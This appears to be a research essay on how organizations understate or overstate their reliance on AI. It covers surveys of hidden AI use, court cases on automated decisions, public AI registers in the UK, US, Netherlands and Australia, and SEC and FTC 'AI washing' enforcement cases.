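*Underreporting of AI use* (2024), by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did, a gap of 30 percentage points. Xia and colleagues cite the study for the claim that people's reports of their own use of generative AI were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. The study doesn't quite show this, because the figure of 40 points is the largest difference between estimates from separate surveys of AI use in the same setting. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas gives the example of one survey that finds 40% of people using AI and another that finds 80%.

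The researchers attribute most of the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Asking about other people is a standard way around it, because students who are ashamed of using AI can safely say that their friends use it. Each student is also someone else's peer, so the two answers should roughly match on average, according to the University of Chicago. Many students in a second group, asked to explain the gap, mentioned shame or the fear of seeming unable to do the work. Imas thinks the true figure is closer to 90%, but nobody checked what the students did on their computers.

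Students may instead overestimate how much others use AI, as they often do with heavy drinking. The Hechinger Report quotes one student who thought a small group of users had led some students to assume that most used AI. The wording of the question could also explain some of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90% believed that the average student on campus used AI. If 60% of students did use it, the typical student was a user, and everyone could honestly have answered yes.

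That wouldn't explain the answers about frequency so easily. The median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the students' most common answer for themselves was zero to one. Some underreporting therefore seems likely, but the survey can't show how much. It is even weaker evidence about offices. Imas points out that staff in a workplace that encourages AI could instead overstate how much they use it.

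An employer that wants a better figure can ask staff whether they use AI through a method that protects their privacy. In one version of a method that Imas mentions, each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 80% say yes, about 50 of those points come from the coin. The other 30 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 60% of staff use AI. Managers can't tell whether any particular employee who said "yes" uses AI. The method works less well if people don't want to admit their use of AI even to themselves.

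### Why managers may prefer not to know

Senior managers often know that staff use AI without permission but not how much. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations. Leaders at all but one described unapproved use as common, and one leader estimated that 80% or 90% of people did it. The remaining organization had blocked unapproved tools early, though a block on the company's network can't stop staff from using a personal phone at home. These are leaders' impressions, and they reported no use in safety-critical systems, so the interviews provide little evidence of how far AI drives important decisions.

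A manager who learns how an employee uses AI may have to act on it. Suppose a recruiter saves ten hours a week by privately asking a chatbot to rank applicants. Her employer may have to notify applicants under Colorado's law, assess the chatbot's security, or ask permission from a client whose contract restricts the use of AI. These duties usually apply whether or not her manager knows about the chatbot, but in practice nobody sends a notice or starts a review for a use that appears in no record. Her manager can therefore avoid this work, and still benefit from the ten hours, by not asking how she saved them.

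An unenforced ban may suit such a manager even better. It makes the recruiter less likely to mention the chatbot, and if something goes wrong, the employer can say she broke the rules. But many employers have better reasons for a ban, such as keeping applicants' data out of outside systems, and a manager may lack the means to enforce it.

A manager who avoids finding out how much his staff use AI reports the same low figure as one who simply doesn't know. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the manager had reason to suspect and how he responded. Expense claims for chatbot subscriptions, or a sudden doubling of one person's output, would give him a reason to ask. If he then turned down a cheap anonymous survey because "we'd have to report it", his ignorance was deliberate. If he had no such warning, or asked and got false answers, his ignorance was probably genuine.

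Another useful sign of deliberate understatement would be that a company looks into its AI use for some audiences but not others. It might count its chatbot users carefully for a presentation on productivity, then tell a regulator that it can't tell whether its recruiters use chatbots. A company that simply didn't know would be just as uncertain in the presentation. It should also correct its figures once it learned they were wrong.

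### Why a quarter of businesses and half of employees can both be right

Two American surveys seem to show hidden use on a huge scale. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Yet 53% of US employees say they use it at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). It is tempting to conclude that about half of the employees who use AI are hiding it from their employers, but the surveys measure different things:

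| | Census Bureau | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Businesses | Employees |
| Who answers | Someone on behalf of the business | The employee |
| Period | The past two weeks | At least a few times a year |
| Result | About 25% | 53% |

The first difference could produce the whole gap, even if nobody hid any use of AI. Most businesses are small, but large ones employ many more people each. For example, out of 100 businesses, 75 might have four employees each and not use AI, while the other 25 have 100 employees each and all use it. Only 25% of the businesses would then use AI. If 59% of the staff at the larger ones used it, that would be 1,475 of the 2,800 employees, or 53%.

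The surveys also cover different time periods. An employee who asked a chatbot for help in March and again in July would count as a user for Gallup, but her employer could truthfully report no use for two weeks in October. Only 16% of employees told Gallup that they used AI daily. Anyone who compared that figure with the Census Bureau's could conclude, just as wrongly, that businesses exaggerate their use of AI. Gallup also surveys government employees, who don't work for businesses.

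Hidden use may still explain part of the gap. The person who answers a survey for a business may not know that its accountant uses a chatbot, or may not think this counts as the business using AI. To measure concealment, researchers would need to ask employers and their staff the same question about the same two weeks, and compare the answers within each workplace. They would also need to ask what staff used AI for, because some uses, such as planning an office party, don't affect any decision that matters to a regulator.

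## Public agencies: legitimacy, legal authority and public registers

Someone applying for a visa or a benefit usually has only one agency to apply to, whereas a customer who distrusts an insurer's software can switch insurers. In return, officials may use only the powers that legislation gives them, often have to give reasons, and must answer to courts and elected politicians for the result. An agency that admits software settles most of its cases therefore risks its reputation, and a court may also overturn the decisions.

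In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a body that advises US agencies on procedure, Karanicolas (2024) argues that agencies owe their place in the constitutional system partly to their expertise and human character. An agency that hands its judgment to software weakens the case for giving it the power to decide. Karanicolas also warns that AI could further erode public trust in government, which is already very low.

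### When no authorized person has decided

In some legal systems, an official act can fail because nobody with the power to decide actually made a decision, as in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115. The official sent the letter without reading it. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later cancelled only a small part of the interest.

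All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but two still ruled against Pintarich. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority found that no decision had been made because no official had gone through a mental process and reached a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, partly because automated systems can now make complex decisions without any human mental process.

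The software in that case only filled in a letter, but the majority's reasoning could cause trouble for an agency that relies heavily on AI. A claimant who could show that no official had considered her file might argue that the refusal had no legal effect. The agency would naturally reply that an official had decided. A nominal reviewer could support that reply without ever changing an outcome, though a court might find that clicking "approve" involved too little thought to count as a decision.

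However, the tax office itself argued that nobody had decided to cancel the interest Pintarich owed, since this allowed it to pursue the money. The doctrine gives an agency a reason to exaggerate the human role when it wants to defend an outcome, but to deny that role when it wants to avoid being bound by it.

Legislation can change these incentives. Australia's social security law treats a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision by the head of the department, so the department doesn't need to claim that an official made it. German law allows a fully automated administrative decision only if legislation permits it and the case involves no discretion. An agency with discretionary cases therefore has a reason to say that an official decided them.

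Canadian courts have paid less attention to how much the software contributed. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur challenged the refusal of a work permit for his planned elevator business. He argued that the immigration department had based its decision on AI, in the form of a tool called Chinook. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He added that the court would uphold a reasonable decision and set aside an unreasonable one, whether or not AI was involved.

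The officer's notes support the finding that a person engaged with the case. In them, the officer criticises the business plan for leaving out warehouse space and offering an engineer a below-average salary. The notes don't show how Chinook presented the file or whether that affected the officer's view. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department maintains that Chinook uses no AI for decision-making and makes no recommendations. The judge therefore described a larger role for AI than the department did.

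A 2024 case, *Mehrara*, also concerned Chinook, and Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up what applicants are entitled to know about such tools as "not much at all". An agency in this position can defend a decision by showing that an officer gave adequate reasons, while the applicant can't easily find out how far software shaped those reasons.

### What citizens think of automated government

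Agencies have more reason to play down AI if citizens object to it. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of US adults thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions. But experiments that compare human and automated decisions give more mixed results.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge three ways of making decisions in the European Union: by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but saw no difference between that arrangement and the combination when judging the process or its results. A government that wanted to protect its legitimacy would therefore gain by describing AI as the politicians' assistant.

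Other experiments suggest that many people care more about performance. Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 Americans choose between pairs of decision-makers for pretrial release or bank loans, and gave them error rates and other measures of performance for each pair. When performance was equal, participants leaned towards humans overall, because some expected humans to do better in the real world. Another group expected algorithms to do better and preferred those.

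Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) found even less of a penalty. The 958 Dutch adults in their study read scenarios about the media, health and justice, and often rated specific decisions by AI as highly as those by human experts, or higher. Yet many of them worried about the risks of automated decisions in general. Distrust of officials can also make automation more acceptable. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) found that Black Americans looked more favourably on automated traffic enforcement when they saw a police force with few Black officers. An agency with a reputation for bias might therefore gain by overstating the role of software in its decisions.

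People generally trust and accept AI in public services more when a human is involved. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people in the UK about AI that processed visas and parking permits. More human involvement tended to make the system more acceptable, although it had less effect on whether people thought it fair. In an experiment in Japan on AI-written care plans for older people, Naomi Aoki (2021) found that trust rose when she assured participants that humans were still part of the decision process.

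Aoki's result comes closest to showing that a human can restore legitimacy without changing any decisions, because the assurance alone had an effect. But participants may reasonably have assumed that the humans would correct mistakes. A better test would be to tell all participants that an official reviews each case, and to tell some of them that the official spends ten seconds on it and has never changed an outcome. If trust stayed high in that group, people would value the official's presence for its own sake. If it fell sharply, agencies with nominal review would have a strong reason to hide their override rates.

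Ben Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed government algorithms, because people often can't perform the oversight the rules expect. On this view, a human signature does more harm the more it reassures people, because it discourages them from asking whether the agency should use the software at all.

### What Robodebt's operators stood to lose

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much an agency can lose when someone finally examines an automated process. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. When the figures didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, it often spread a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of the supposedly overpaid benefits.

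Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights in which she earned nothing. The scheme could then bill her for benefits she was entitled to. It used arithmetic, not AI, but it replaced much of the work staff had done to check earnings with employers.

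A government lawyer warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled against several of the debts. The department did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few people learned of his reasoning. Other recipients kept receiving demands until the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

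By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It had to return the money and later agreed to pay hundreds of millions more in compensation. In 2023, a royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies.

The case is good evidence that officials may resist scrutiny when the legal authority for an automated process is doubtful, but weaker evidence that agencies understate their reliance on automation. The government had openly promised large savings from the scheme, and it most needed to hide that the debts were unlawful.

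### The UK's register of algorithms

Public registers are meant to let outsiders find such systems before they fail. The UK introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. Public bodies use it to publish how a tool works, what it is for and how it affects decisions. In *Government Departments*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Murray (2026) says the standard covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". It became mandatory for central government in 2024, but the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions and only encourages other public bodies to publish.

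Departments were slow to comply. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year. That implies only about six appeared in the first two and a half years. Yet when the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in late 2023, 37% said they had already deployed AI. Some of that AI would have been outside the register's scope, but probably not nearly all of it. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the small number of records.

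The register has since grown. *Designing transparency for government AI* puts it at 125 records in 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which is undated, contains 136 from 73 public bodies. The government reached its target of publishing every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. However, a department can meet that target without listing tools it failed to identify or tools it decided did not "significantly influence" decisions.

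Even a complete list would not show how far agencies rely on AI. One record could describe a chatbot that answers a few questions a day, and another a system that selects thousands of benefit claims for investigation.

### US inventories and the "principal basis" test

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, covers planned, pilot, active and recently retired uses, whether an agency built the AI or bought it. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies don't have to submit an inventory, and most basic and applied research is exempt. An agency can report common commercial uses, such as summarising a long report or writing a first draft, once for the whole organization, but must list any high-impact use separately.

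The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this a 105% increase, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. Government Executive used a 2024 total of 1,757, whereas Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130.

Neither percentage measures how much more agencies used AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase if the higher 2024 total is right. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency hadn't greatly changed its use of AI, but had begun to include research projects it previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

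How an agency describes a system also determines the agency's duties. In its memo M-25-21, OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. The agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and meet several other requirements. If the agency can't comply or obtain a waiver, it must stop using the AI.

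Brookings contrasts this test with the Biden administration's, which covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The two tests differ less than those phrases suggest, because the Biden memo also used "principal basis" in its definitions and applied the broader phrase to a list of sensitive uses. Agencies still responded to the new wording. Among uses that Brookings could match across both years, 175 stayed in the riskier category and 32 left it, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

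The change from "a" to "the" could matter because a decision can have several principal bases, such as an AI score and an interview, but only one thing can be *the* principal basis. If agencies applied the narrower wording, they exempted systems that the memo covers. But eight uses also moved into the high-impact category, so agencies didn't use the new test only to exempt systems.

Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for AI that OMB presumes is high-impact but the agency has decided is not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI played any part in a decision. Some agencies removed high-impact labels around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the requirements. They may have done so to avoid the requirements,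 or because the deadline prompted them to check their labels.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), an August 2026 memo from the government's personnel office, shows how the "principal basis" test might work in hiring. The memo encourages agencies to use more AI. It advises that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and justifies the decision from the record. If officials merely approve the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, regardless of its written procedures.

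This is a sensible rule against nominal review, but it concerns how officials justify decisions rather than how far AI changes them. Suppose officials at the hypothetical claims agency studied every file and wrote their own reasons, but seeing the AI's recommendation first changed 15% of outcomes. By Kupor's reasoning, the AI probably wouldn't be a principal basis for their decisions. The inventory wouldn't reveal the 15%, because it has no question about override rates or what officials would have decided without AI.

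Agencies also omit information they are required to report. According to Brookings, more than 85% of high-impact AI uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risks. An earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress, found that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate AI inventories for 2022.

### What auditors found at two agencies

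The US tax agency, the IRS, shows why entries can be missing. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the agency had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory in June 2025 and could withhold 65 of them from the public because they were sensitive or exempt research. At least one entry also covered several uses. The IRS had developed a tool to select tax returns for research audits, then adopted it in two other units to choose whom to audit for suspected non-compliance, but listed all three uses together.

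The auditors also found AI that was missing even from the internal list. One example was the technology that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they hadn't known it used AI. Another was a set of tools that helped criminal investigators gather information online. Criminal investigation officials said that OMB's earlier instructions were unclear and that listing the tools could have exposed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement.

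The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small companies with loans and contracts, didn't publish an inventory of its AI uses until March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020. Its officials told auditors that they couldn't determine the reason for the delay, and cited missing documents and staff turnover (GAO's *Uses and Risks for Small Business Contracting and Innovation Research* (2026)). That explanation is hard to disprove, but SBA officials had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programs, according to ExecutiveGov, and a senator asked in 2024 why the agency had not reported it. By 2024 at the latest, then, the agency had a clear reason to look into the omission. It kept an internal inventory that year but didn't publish it.

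### The Dutch register

The Netherlands launched a national algorithm register in December 2022. It asks public bodies to describe the algorithms they use, including simple ones without AI, and especially those that affect citizens. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 central government organizations. The organizations reported 433 AI systems but had entered only 5% of them in the register.

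This is unusually good evidence of a gap, because the organizations themselves told an auditor about systems they had not told the public about. But the government had not yet made registration a general legal duty, and some of the systems were experiments, so most of the organizations may have just put off an optional task. The survey also counted systems rather than decisions, so it can't show whether the missing 95% mattered more or less than the rest.

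### What suppliers tell public buyers

Agencies can't accurately report what they don't know about the software they buy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that suppliers had completed for a coalition of US state and local governments, each with 23 open questions. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used the fact sheets.

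Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for this. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. On training data, 22 provided little or no useful information. One supplier wrote only that a model was trained on "tens of thousands of images", and a city could not tell from this whether the images resembled its own streets.

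Some suppliers held back because they worried that competitors could obtain their answers through public records requests. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. Many also treated the form as an advertisement, which makes sense given the coalition's decision to publish the answers in a searchable catalogue. One, for example, said its product cut the time needed to write a report by 70% to 90%.

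The study measured missing technical information, not how far agencies relied on the products. But an agency that doesn't know how often a tool is wrong can't tell whether an official who accepts 98% of its recommendations is being sensible or careless. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments use the forms to start a conversation with suppliers and rely on audits and trials to assess the products. A trial could also measure how often the tool changes officials' decisions.

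### Security, fraud control and short staffing

Security is a good reason to keep some details secret. A hostile government could use a list of the weaknesses in a border agency's software, and a suspect who knew that investigators' software searched a website could avoid it. But an agency can withhold details without presenting a partial list as complete. The Justice Department acknowledges that its inventory is incomplete because of legal restrictions on sharing information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

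Under OMB's rules, an agency that can't publish one detail about an AI use must still publish the rest, and it can't withhold a use to prevent embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. The need to keep information from the public doesn't explain why the criminal investigators' tools were missing from the IRS's internal inventory. GAO suggests that the agency could list such tools in general terms and keep the details in a separate, restricted inventory.

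Fraud control can justify hiding the signs that make a claim look suspicious, but it hardly justifies hiding the share of flagged claims that officials refuse.

Lack of staff is probably the best explanation for many of the gaps. One IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and the agency suspended its quality checks on inventory entries after staff cuts. Honest officials who were short of time would leave many of the same fields blank as officials with something to hide.

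The pattern of omissions could help to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate concealment. If staff shortages were the whole explanation, an agency would be about as likely to omit a meeting scheduler as a tool that selects people for investigation, or perhaps more likely, since nobody would notice that the scheduler was missing. An agency that listed its harmless tools but omitted the consequential ones would look more suspicious, unless security explained the difference. Investigators could also check how an agency responded when someone pointed out an omission. The IRS began adding its ID.me uses to the inventory after GAO reported them, as one would expect after an honest mistake.

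### Australia's new privacy duty

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require most federal agencies, and businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision.

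The duty covers any computer program, so an agency can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI. Robodebt's averaging would have been covered. It also includes programs that only contribute to a decision, so adding an official doesn't remove the duty. This makes it harder to escape than the US high-impact test, as the claims agency illustrates:

| How the claims agency uses AI | High-impact in the US, by Kupor's reasoning | In scope of the UK register | Must appear in an Australian privacy policy |
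|---|---|---|---|
| Officials approve recommendations without opening the files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials study every file, but the AI still changes 15% of outcomes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| The AI summarises files, and officials check them and decide | Probably not | Arguable | Arguable |

But the Australian duty requires much less detail than the UK register. The policy must list the kinds of personal information that the programs use, the kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute. An agency whose officials only nominally review the software's output could place its decisions in the last group and write that software "assists officials with benefit claims". It would not have to publish how often officials override the software or explain what the software recommends. A reader could learn that the agency uses automation, but not what share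 of the outcomes the software settles.

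## Reasons to overstate the role of AI

The strongest objection to the idea that organizations generally understate their reliance on AI is that many of them gain by claiming to have more AI than they do. This practice is called AI washing, after "greenwashing", the exaggeration of a company's environmental record. Some suppliers that filled in disclosure forms for US governments treated them as advertisements, which gave them little reason to understate what their products could do.

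### Who rewards claims about AI

Investors are the most obvious audience for overstatement. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) compared what 721 US companies outside the technology industry told investors about AI on quarterly earnings calls with the share of their jobs that involved AI. Talk about AI did not predict AI hiring over the next two years. It was associated with higher share returns around the announcement, but over the following 180 trading days the market penalized companies whose talk was not matched by hiring. Companies whose managers' pay depended heavily on the share price were more likely to talk more about AI without hiring for it.

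Li left out talk about AI that companies bought from others, so the study tests claims about building AI rather than relying on it. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool might let it reject 460 of 500 applicants without employing any AI engineers. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that measures of AI capture different things, such as inventing it or using it, and can lead to different conclusions.

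Companies that talk heavily about AI but invest little in it also seem to be a minority. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) classified 12.4% of about 45,000 quarterly observations of Chinese listed companies as strong on AI rhetoric and weak on investment, although that share depends on the cutoffs the researchers chose. *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) found that US companies with more AI-skilled staff are more likely to mention AI in their annual reports.

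Customers reward claims about AI too. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, and many of its latest cases concern claims made to other businesses, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). A business that believes its supplier's exaggeration may repeat it to its own customers.

Government pressure to adopt AI could have a similar effect. If a ministry ranks agencies by how many AI systems they use, a manager has a reason to list a chatbot that nobody uses. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites Chinese studies that found AI washing especially common in state-subsidized sectors, but it attributes this to weak market discipline rather than pressure to adopt AI.

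### The algorithm as scapegoat

An organization may also exaggerate a machine's role to avoid blame for an unpopular choice. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine included only seven of its more than 1,300 junior doctors among the first 5,000 people to receive a Covid-19 vaccine. When the doctors protested, a manager blamed the algorithm. Staff had written it as a simple formula that gave people points for factors such as age.

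Organizations can blame software for decisions that people made. This reverses the "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for the failures of automated systems. The excuse works best on people who think software is neutral or beyond anyone's control. It is less useful in court, where an organization usually has to answer for the tools it chose. An agency might therefore tell angry claimants that "the system" refused them, but tell a judge that an official made the decision.

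### Hidden workers and the penalties for AI washing

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began its enforcement in March 2024 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC (2024) found that both had told clients they used AI in ways they did not. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024).

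Two cases in 2025 involved companies that concealed human work by claiming it was automated. Presto sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders and said it eliminated human order taking. The SEC found that workers overseas, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of orders placed through the version that used Presto's own technology. The first model of that version needed a person for every order, according to Cooley PubCo.

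Nate was a shopping app that supposedly completed online purchases by itself. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it succeeded without human help 93% to 97% of the time, and raised more than $42 million. The SEC's complaint alleges that contract workers handled most orders and that engineers secretly processed purchases during investor demonstrations, according to *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?* (Nisli, 2026). Prosecutors put the true automation rate at "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. The indictment, quoted by GMA Network, also alleges that Saniger called the automation figures a trade secret to explain why he withheld them.

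Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports that the SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then brought three in August and September.

| Company | Claim | What authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | AI used client data to shape its investment advice | It had no such algorithm | $225,000 penalty |
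| Global Predictions (2024) | It used AI in its services | It did not use AI as claimed | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto (2025) | Its system eliminated human order taking | People took most of the orders | Settlement without a fine |
| Nate (2025) | Software completed 93% to 97% of purchases | Almost none | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |
| PGI Global (2025) | An AI platform traded for investors | No platform existed | Founder sentenced to 20 years in February 2026 |
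| GenesisAI (August 2026) | Its marketplace for AI models had a customer waiting list | There was no list, and the marketplace was never viable | Former chief executive to pay a $50,000 penalty and hand over $50,000 plus interest |
| Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro (September 2026) | AI produced trading signals or ran trading bots | There was no real trading platform, and the bots did not exist | Both cases pending in early November |

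Several of these were ordinary frauds with AI in the sales pitch, and they provide little evidence of how established companies describe real systems. GenesisAI's alleged lies were mostly about demand and revenue. It raised more than $5.3 million, according to *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering* (Perera, 2026), so the payments were about 2% of that. A penalty of that size would not make such a scheme unprofitable even if detection were certain, though some offenders, such as PGI Global's founder, Palafox, lose far more. Investors can also sue, and their class actions over AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026).

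The number of cases can't show whether overstatement is more common than understatement. The SEC protects investors, who are more likely to lose money when a company exaggerates its technology than when it plays it down. No agency of comparable size looks for employers that understate their use of AI on behalf of rejected applicants. Overstatement can also be easier to expose, because hundreds of hidden workers know they are doing the job, while fewer people may know when software does it.

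### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies can also blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. Falling sales and overhiring reflect badly on managers, while replacing people with software can make a company look advanced. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, calls blaming AI a "very investor-friendly message" in PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*.

Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* reports that nearly 60% of US hiring managers in a Resume.org survey said they emphasize AI when explaining job cuts or reduced hiring because people view it more favorably than financial constraints. Only 9% said that AI had fully replaced certain roles, but 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new staff, so many of those who emphasized AI may have been exaggerating a real cause rather than inventing one.

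The research firm Forrester estimates that AI was the main cause of fewer than 100,000 of the more than 1.2 million US job losses in 2025. One of its analysts calls AI washing "pervasive" in Mint's *Are bots replacing workers?*. Employers attributed 54,836 announced cuts to AI that year, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). Forrester's estimate doesn't show that they blamed AI too often, because the true number could be higher than 54,836 and still be under 100,000.

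Forrester's other evidence is more useful. According to Jacobs in *The new corporate alibi*, Forrester reported in January 2026 that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature AI applications ready to do the work. These companies were attributing layoffs to AI that they only hoped would replace the workers. They might turn out to be right, and the report's "many" doesn't show how common this is, but checking whether a company has a mature application can at least identify individual cases.

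The latest figures are also hard to interpret. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total, up from 1,265 in October, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the count, told Marketplace that Procter & Gamble and Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" large cuts to AI (*First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow*, 2026). The total may therefore depend partly on how his firm reads vague announcements. Procter & Gamble plans to make its cuts by 2030, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), so nobody can yet check whether software will do the work.

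There is no reliable figure for how often employers wrongly blame AI for job cuts. To produce one, researchers could take a sample of announcements, list the tasks of the people who left, and find out a year later who or what was doing them. If the tasks were no longer done because orders had fallen, AI was not the cause. If staff in another country had taken over, the company would have done much what Nate allegedly did.

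### Does the direction depend on the audience?

The evidence of AI washing shows that organizations do not always understate AI's role, but it is compatible with the narrower hypothesis that the direction of misreporting depends on the audience. An organization would overstate AI's role to people who reward automation, such as investors, and understate it to people who can impose duties or object, such as regulators and staff. With investors, it may have much to gain and nothing to lose from disclosing its use of AI, so it would have no reason to understate and might be tempted to exaggerate.

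The hypothetical bank where software accounted for 15% of job cuts could both overstate and understate AI's role. It might tell investors that AI had made all the cuts possible, and leave the automation box on its New York layoff notice blank.

Real examples only partly support the idea that companies change their account of AI to suit the audience. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had no algorithm of the kind it had advertised, then claimed one again in a 2022 press release, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*. Its account changed with the audience, but it gave the regulator an accurate one. Presto said in August 2023 that its system took more than 95% of orders without human intervention, but acknowledged in its SEC filings that November that people helped with 70%, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*.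 Presto had learned of the SEC's investigation in October, so fear of being caught may explain that change better than the difference in audience.

*Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) comes closest to a systematic comparison, measuring both AI washing and its opposite, "AI hushing". Ju sorted US companies into ten bands relative to their peers, first by how much they discussed their AI investments and then by their share of AI-skilled staff, and subtracted the second rank from the first. A positive score suggests overstatement and a negative one understatement. The average was −0.93 in annual reports and 0.54 on earnings calls.

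The hypothesis would predict this if managers are more careful in a formal filing than when talking to investors. But the support is weak, because the median score was zero in both, the two samples include different sets of companies, and the averages are small compared with the spread of scores (the standard deviation in annual reports was about 5). Investors are also the main audience for both. Ju's central finding points towards overstatement, since companies under more technological pressure from rivals tended to talk up AI more than they invested in it.

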